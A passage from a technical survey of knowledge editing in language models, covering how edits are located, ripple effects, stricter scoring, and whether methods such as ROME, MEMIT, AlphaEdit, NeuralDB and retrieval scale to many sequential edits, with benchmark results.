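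To find the lookup layers, they used a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Then they fine-tuned only those layers to change the sport the model associated with 16 or 64 of the athletes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned an equal number of weights selected by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model. They ran these tests on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

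The choice of layers mattered most when the test did not resemble the edit. On multiple-choice questions, only the models edited at the lookup layers regularly gave the new sport, beating the alternatives by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

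Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. In Guo's tests, edits guided by it often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their own method also selects layers for a whole group of facts, so it does not support the idea that each fact has its own best layer. Their results do suggest that location affects how thoroughly an edit replaces the old fact, which a rewrite score cannot measure. The evidence is strongest for the facts about athletes. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions, but the retraining test did not distinguish between the methods because none of the edited models recovered the old answers.

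A good location does not guarantee a good edit either. Following the warning from Hase and colleagues, Park and Jo chose layers for their diffusion models by measuring edits directly. The best edits were at the last subject token in early-to-middle layers, a range that partly overlapped the traced one. Diffusion models were about as easy to edit as ordinary ones when answers were one token long. When answers were four tokens long, efficacy fell from 0.92 to 0.27 in the diffusion model LLaDA, but only from 0.98 to 0.89 in LLaMA-3, an ordinary model of the same size.

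The cause was a mismatch between editing and generation. To change a footballer's team to "Inter Miami", the editor searches for a value that makes the model predict both words while both are masked. During generation, the model fills in one word and then predicts the other with the first visible, a case the search never covered. In LLaDA, revealing a single correct token made the model get a later one wrong in 33% to 53% of edits that had worked with everything masked. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, efficacy on four-token answers rose from 0.27 to 0.73, with no change to the edited layers.

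### Ripple effects

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what should follow from an edit. Suppose an editor changes (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) to (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). The model may already have learned a second fact, (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty), which needs no editing. Given both facts, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. Researchers call such changes in related facts ripple effects. The answer to "Who is married to Boris Johnson?" should stay the same.

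ROME and MEMIT miss even the simplest consequence of an edit, the same fact in reverse. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of ROME, using the Space Needle and "the iconic landmark in Seattle" as their example. It arises because ROME attaches the new value to the key for the fact's subject, and a prompt that begins with Apple produces a different key from one that begins with Tim Cook.

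*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests a wider range of consequences. It contains 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to random facts, and 1,000 false edits to facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions about facts at most two steps away. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit, so neither a failed edit nor a gap in the model's knowledge can explain a low score.

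The table shows percentage accuracy on GPT-2 XL for four of the six kinds of question. In the example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of question | What should hold after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
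| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The editors did much better when a question only used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Their average accuracy over all six kinds of question ranged from 38% to 66% across the models. Logical generalization was especially hard for popular subjects, which have more related facts to update. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

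The last row of the table is surprising because ROME scored 75.4 for specificity on CounterFact. However, CounterFact asks about other subjects, such as other linebackers, while RippleEdits asks for other facts about the same subject. ROME replaces an MLP layer's whole output at the subject's last token, and its penalty only discourages changes to how the model continues "Prince is a". An edit to a fact about Prince is therefore more likely to change the model's answer about his mother than its answer about another musician's sibling.

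Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. The edits had disturbed the related facts without producing the right answers. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, so the model could often work out the consequences of a fact it had just read. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit along chains of related facts, and describes logical generalization as the hardest kind of ripple effect.

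MQuAKE tests longer chains. Its questions combine two to four facts, each of which GPT-J can recall separately, and the editor changes one or more of them. Each question has three wordings, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly. The table gives GPT-J's pass rates on false edits, with each question's edits made separately. The unedited model's score is for the old answers.

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step questions, reasoning written out |
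|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

On a test of 1,868 questions about real changes between 2021 and 2023, models edited with ROME or MEMIT recalled every edited fact but correctly answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions. Having the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 11.3%. This splits a question such as "Who is the prime minister's wife?" into two simpler ones, who the prime minister is and who that person's wife is, which edited models answer better.

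Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, builds on this. Like SERAC, it leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as text. SERAC retrieves one edit for a whole question, whereas MeLLo has the model break the question into parts and looks for a relevant edit at each step. If the edit contradicts the model's tentative answer, the model revises that answer before moving on. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 85.9% of the questions about real changes and 38.9% of those about false edits. Accuracy on the false edits fell to 14.2% when the memory held the edits for 3,000 questions, still above MEMIT's 5.4%.

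### When the right answer is undefined

Benchmarks for ripple effects assume that someone knows what should follow from an edit, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that often nobody does. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, many new addresses are possible, with little reason to prefer one. Philosophers have worked on the general problem, belief revision, for decades without agreeing on a single theory.

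A bare triple adds to the problem because it has no source or context. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would ask who says so and whether someone moved it. Existing datasets also mostly replace true facts with false ones, although earlier research had found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes. When an edit fails to spread, the cause may be the model rather than the editor. The model may never have been consistent, or it may reproduce the views of the different authors in its training data instead of holding one set of beliefs.

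To get a definite standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on sentences whose dependencies they had set. In this artificial world, for instance, someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences can calculate how probable "architect" should become after an edit to a person's education. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

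This critique limits which questions a benchmark can fairly include, and it weakens results on far-fetched edits. It is a weak excuse for the failures on MQuAKE's real changes, where the correct answers, such as who the prime minister's wife is, are on record.

### Stricter scoring

Efficacy scores have also fallen under stricter testing. Yang and colleagues took the free-generation test on which MEND had done badly and applied it to other editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, making one edit at a time. On zsRE, ROME's efficacy fell from 0.964 under the usual scoring to 0.741, and MEMIT's from 0.950 to 0.685. On QAEdit, a set of question-answering edits, MEMIT's fell from 0.929 to 0.552. The usual scoring, which is more lenient, had put MEND roughly level with ROME and MEMIT on zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, but under free generation both scored far higher than MEND on all three.

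The usual specificity score is flawed in a different way, because it can test whether an edited model has preserved an answer that the unedited model never gave. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 zsRE questions that edits should not affect. Its answers matched the dataset's, which the score treats as the ones to preserve, only 33% of the time.

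Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model before and after the edit. One of their measures is the share of questions for which the most probable next token stays the same. They tested this measure on MEMIT with 2,000 CounterFact edits, varying $\lambda$, MEMIT's weight on old memories, from 150 to 1.5 million. The usual score, which compares two objects, ranged only from 87.1% to 89.7%, while the new measure ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. At the standard setting, the usual score was within two points of the unedited model's, yet the most probable next token had changed on almost a quarter of the questions. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as "MIT" in place of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", so the new measure probably overstates the damage.

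Edits can also be longer than a triple. Some editors insert a whole passage, and a model may then reproduce the passage without being able to answer questions about its individual facts. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) attributes this to a shortcut, in which the surrounding text makes each fact easy to predict during editing. The paper's method randomly disturbs the model's information about the positions of the surrounding words during the edit, so that the model has to learn each fact more independently of its context.

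In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that treat the new fact as true, and the target model trains on them. The method doesn't rely on a single prompt or require finding where the fact is stored. The documents can supply the context and consequences that a triple lacks, but the method takes much more computation than a ROME edit. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared it with weight edits and prompting. They tested whether an inserted fact influenced answers several steps removed from it and whether the model kept asserting it when challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model represented it internally like a genuine fact. Weight edits and prompting both fell short, although prompting had done well on RippleEdits. Training on documents often succeeded, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world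 remained fragile, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine ones.

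## Whether editing scales to many facts: results from 2024 to 2026

MEMIT added 10,000 facts to GPT-J in one update, while ROME failed when it added the same facts one after another. The two results differ in the problem as well as the editor. In batch editing, the editor starts with all the new keys and values and computes one weight change that fits them all together. In sequential editing, facts arrive one at a time or in small groups, and each change starts from the weights left by the previous one.

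Editing facts in sequence is harder than editing them in one batch for two reasons. MEMIT's formula protects the values stored for keys drawn from ordinary text and fits the keys in the current batch, but it does not account for earlier edits, so a new edit can overwrite them. The editor also computes each new key and target value from a model that earlier edits have changed, so errors can build up. Corrections to a model in use still arrive in sequence. Rerunning all the edits as one batch from the original weights for every new fact would avoid both problems, but it would require storing the keys and values of all earlier edits.

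### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject appearing twice, and used ROME to add each sample to GPT-J one fact at a time. Efficacy stayed near 100% up to a turning point, which came after as few as 100 edits or as many as 1,000, depending on the sample. Before that point, specificity fell steadily and the model slowly lost facts from earlier edits, even though the new edits concerned other subjects. At the turning point, the model lost a large number of earlier edits at once, new edits began to fail, and scores on four standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, collapsed.

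A single update could cause the collapse. Gupta and colleagues called such updates disabling edits and found that they moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Models edited with MEMIT went through the same phases of gradual and sudden forgetting. Models fine-tuned with a limit on weight changes forgot earlier edits much faster than those edited with ROME but never collapsed suddenly, and models edited with MEND forgot them almost immediately.

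### AlphaEdit: changes that existing keys cannot feel

One response is to restrict where the weights may change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, take a matrix $K_0$ of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and removes the rest. Multiplying any weight change $\Delta$ by $P$ then gives

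$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

The sampled keys therefore still produce the values $V_0$, however large the edit is. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the values produced by the keys of earlier edits.

Suppose that every stored key in the two-dimensional layer used earlier to explain ROME is $(1, 0)$, which leaves the second direction free. To make the key $(1, 1)$ return $(1, 3)$, the editor can change the bottom row of the matrix from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 3)$ without changing the output for $(1, 0)$. If the layer also stores the key $(0, 1)$, no free direction remains. Real layers are closer to this second case, since 100,000 keys rarely leave a direction unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is below 0.01, so the protection is approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys.

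After 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9% and a generalization of 94.2%, against 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Its specificity was 67.9%, well above MEMIT's 51.6% but far below the unedited model's 89.5%, so editing still disrupted many facts it was not meant to change. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6%, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was in specificity (75.5% against 63.6%).

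In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan reran the released code on the three original models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Efficacy, generalization and specificity came within about two points of the published figures on both CounterFact and zsRE. The scores for fluency and for consistency with the new fact did not match the published ones. Consistency on Llama-3-8B was 3.4 instead of 32.4, and the generated text was incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan suspected a fault in the text-generation code. Replacing that code seemed to repair the unedited models' output but not that of the edited ones, so the editing itself may be part of the cause.

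AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B and two small Llama 3.2 models but failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3, where efficacy on CounterFact stayed below 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2 rescales the MLP layer's output in a way that AlphaEdit does not account for. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because their test gave near-random probabilities even before editing.

They also continued past the 3,000 edits of the original evaluation. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact.

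| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

GPT-J's recovery is suspicious. A score of 97.8% over all 10,000 facts means that at least 95% of the first 5,000 were in place at the end, and it is hard to see how 5,000 unrelated edits could have restored them. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the dip is an artifact of the evaluation. The evidence of damage to Llama-3-8B is more convincing because the damage also appears on other tests. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

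### Matching the batch result one edit at a time

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues attributed the decline to how fast the edited weights can grow. They derived upper bounds on the norm of the weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits if each update ignores earlier edits, as in repeated use of ROME or MEMIT. It grows with the logarithm of that number if each update includes a penalty based on earlier keys, as in AlphaEdit. It does not grow if each step reproduces the solution a batch editor would have found for all the facts so far.

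Liu and colleagues give an example in which the matrix is a single number. Every key is 1, the text to be preserved also has weight 1, and the target of every edit is an increase of 1. An editor that does not account for earlier edits adds ½ each time and reaches 5,000 after 10,000 edits. With a penalty for earlier keys, the additions are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and total about 8.8. The batch solution for $t$ edits is $t/(t+1)$, which never exceeds 1.

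These are worst cases. The proofs assume that keys and residuals stay below a fixed size, where a residual is the gap between an edit's target value and the value the matrix gives. This assumption can fail close to collapse, and the weights then grow very rapidly.

To reproduce the batch solution without storing every fact, Liu and colleagues keep a running matrix $A$. It starts as MEMIT's $C_0$, the record of keys from ordinary text, and gains one term per edit:

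$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + e_t\,(A_t^{-1}k_t)^{\top}, \qquad e_t = r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t, \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + k_tk_t^{\top}$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the total weight change after $t$ edits, $k_t$ is the newest fact's key, and $r_t$ is its residual, measured against the original weights. The subtraction in $e_t$ removes what earlier edits already contribute to the output for the new key. The inverse of $A$ then keeps the remaining change small in directions that ordinary text or earlier edits use heavily. $A$ stays the same size however many facts it covers, because the batch formula needs only sums over the edits. In the paper's formulation, penalty methods also include earlier keys in $A$ but omit the subtraction.

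The main test made 10,000 edits one at a time. These are the CounterFact results for Qwen3-8B with MEMIT's objective:

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The specificity scores are very low, but the measure is unusually strict. It counts an unrelated prompt as preserved only if the recorded original answer is the model's most probable output. The 2022 MEMIT evaluation required only that the true object be more probable than the new one, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even editors that leave the weights untouched scored at most 21.6 on the strict measure, which suggests that the model often gave a different answer before any editing. The published Qwen3 scores start at 1,000 edits, so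 the loss of specificity over the first thousand is unknown. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, specificity fell by about a fifth.

Generalization is a more serious weakness, since about half of the reworded prompts failed from the start. Editing the same 10,000 facts in a single batch gave identical scores on all three editing measures, so the remaining errors come from MEMIT's objective and from fitting so many facts into the same matrices, not from editing in sequence. On zsRE, generalization was much higher and fell only from 89.1% to 84.5%.

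Other sequential editors did far worse over long runs. After 6,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the batch-equivalent method had an efficacy of 96.4%, while the best of six other methods had 64.6%. RLEdit, the hypernetwork trained on whole sequences of edits, scored 88.0% after 300 edits and 0% after 6,000. Despite the constant bound, some weights still grew under the batch-equivalent method. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, while the middle layers changed little.

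The fastest version updates the inverse of $A$ step by step and finished 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT. But on Qwen3-8B its efficacy fell to 81.2% because small rounding errors accumulated. Matching the batch result exactly required recomputing the weights from the original ones at every step.

The guarantee holds only if the edits change one layer, or several layers with independent objectives, and the keys and residuals stay fixed. An editor can keep the keys and residuals fixed by computing them from a saved copy of the original weights. But MEMIT spreads each edit across layers in a way that makes their objectives dependent, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the layers above. With that scheme and fixed target values, efficacy on Qwen3-8B was 89.7% after 10,000 edits, compared with 92.1% for the batch. Recomputing each target on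 the current model raised efficacy to 93.8%, so the method can still work well where the proof does not apply.

Some edits still conflict even when the batch solution is exact. If a country changes its prime minister twice, the two edits have the same key but different values, and least squares produces a compromise between them unless someone removes the older pair from the sums. Liu and colleagues also list editing several facts about one subject as an open problem.

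### External stores and retrieval

Another way to avoid accumulated damage is to leave the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested methods of this kind with 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SERAC had an efficacy of zero. GRACE, which replaces an internal activation when it matches a stored key, had an efficacy of 100% but generalized to only 13.8% of rewordings. Putting example facts in the prompt also had an efficacy of 100% and generalized to 51.2% of rewordings, but it took four times as long to run as a model with edited weights. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit, which edits the weights, had an efficacy of 92.5% and generalized to 71.4% of rewordings.

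Fei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralDB*, built a store that works inside an MLP layer. They first showed that the weight changes made by MEMIT and AlphaEdit behave much like a lookup table. When the edited model processes a prompt about one of the new facts, the update adds mostly that fact's residual and almost nothing from the others. NeuralDB makes the lookup explicit. It keeps the original matrix $W$, finds the stored key $k_j$ most similar to the current key $k$, and adds the corresponding residual only if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

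$$v = \begin{cases} Wk + r_j & \text{if } \cos(k, k_j) > \gamma \\ Wk & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Their CounterFact results on Llama-3-8B show the change from 2,000 to 10,000 facts.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 63.5 → 63.4 | 62.8 → 56.6 | 52.0 → 50.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.1 → 75.8 | 94.0 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 54.0 |
| NeuralDB | 99.9 → 99.2 | 86.6 → 85.9 | 88.2 → 85.6 |

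AlphaEdit generalized better than NeuralDB at 2,000 facts, presumably because some rewordings produce keys that fall below NeuralDB's threshold. At 10,000, NeuralDB led on every measure, and its specificity was within four points of the unedited model's. Fei and colleagues report that NeuralDB remains effective at 100,000 facts with no loss of general ability. Its stored facts are also easy to change or delete, so replacing one prime minister with another doesn't produce a compromise between the two.

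The store grows in proportion to the number of facts. Storing 10,000 facts adds about 2.2% to the size of Llama-3-8B, so 100,000 would add roughly 22%. CounterFact also does not test whether asking for a different fact about the same subject wrongly triggers the stored residual, the kind of error RippleEdits found in ROME.

Real updates are more varied than those in CounterFact. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, collected 506,035 question-answer pairs from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and gave them to five models in eight stages. On Llama-2-7b, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates, as did R-ROME, a version of ROME rebuilt to prevent collapse. WISE, which stores edits in separate copies of weights, lasted longer but fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 updates. The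 study did not include AlphaEdit, and the batch-equivalent method came later, so these failures are evidence against only the older editors.

Retrieval did much better. The system stored each question with its answer and, for each new question, added the two most similar stored questions and their answers to the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions, as expected, since the test reused the stored questions. It was 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Answering took at most twice as long. But accuracy on rewordings of older updates declined as the memory filled with similar entries. SERAC's designers had feared a similar problem with its memory.

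Retrieval barely helped with questions that combine two updated facts. The system retrieved both facts in only 10% of cases, probably because such a question does not name the entity that links them. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models struggled to combine them. Thede and colleagues searched with the whole question, whereas MeLLo splits it into parts.

Retrieval is ruled out if the edited model must answer as fast as the original. Among the remaining methods, ordinary fine-tuning beat the specialised editors. Thede and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, on each stage of updates. This worked well for about the first 100,000 updates and then deteriorated. When they blended each new adapter with the previous ones, with a weight of 0.25, the model learned more slowly at first but did better than with plain fine-tuning after roughly 100,000 updates. It kept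 learning new facts to the end of the half-million updates, with very little forgetting.
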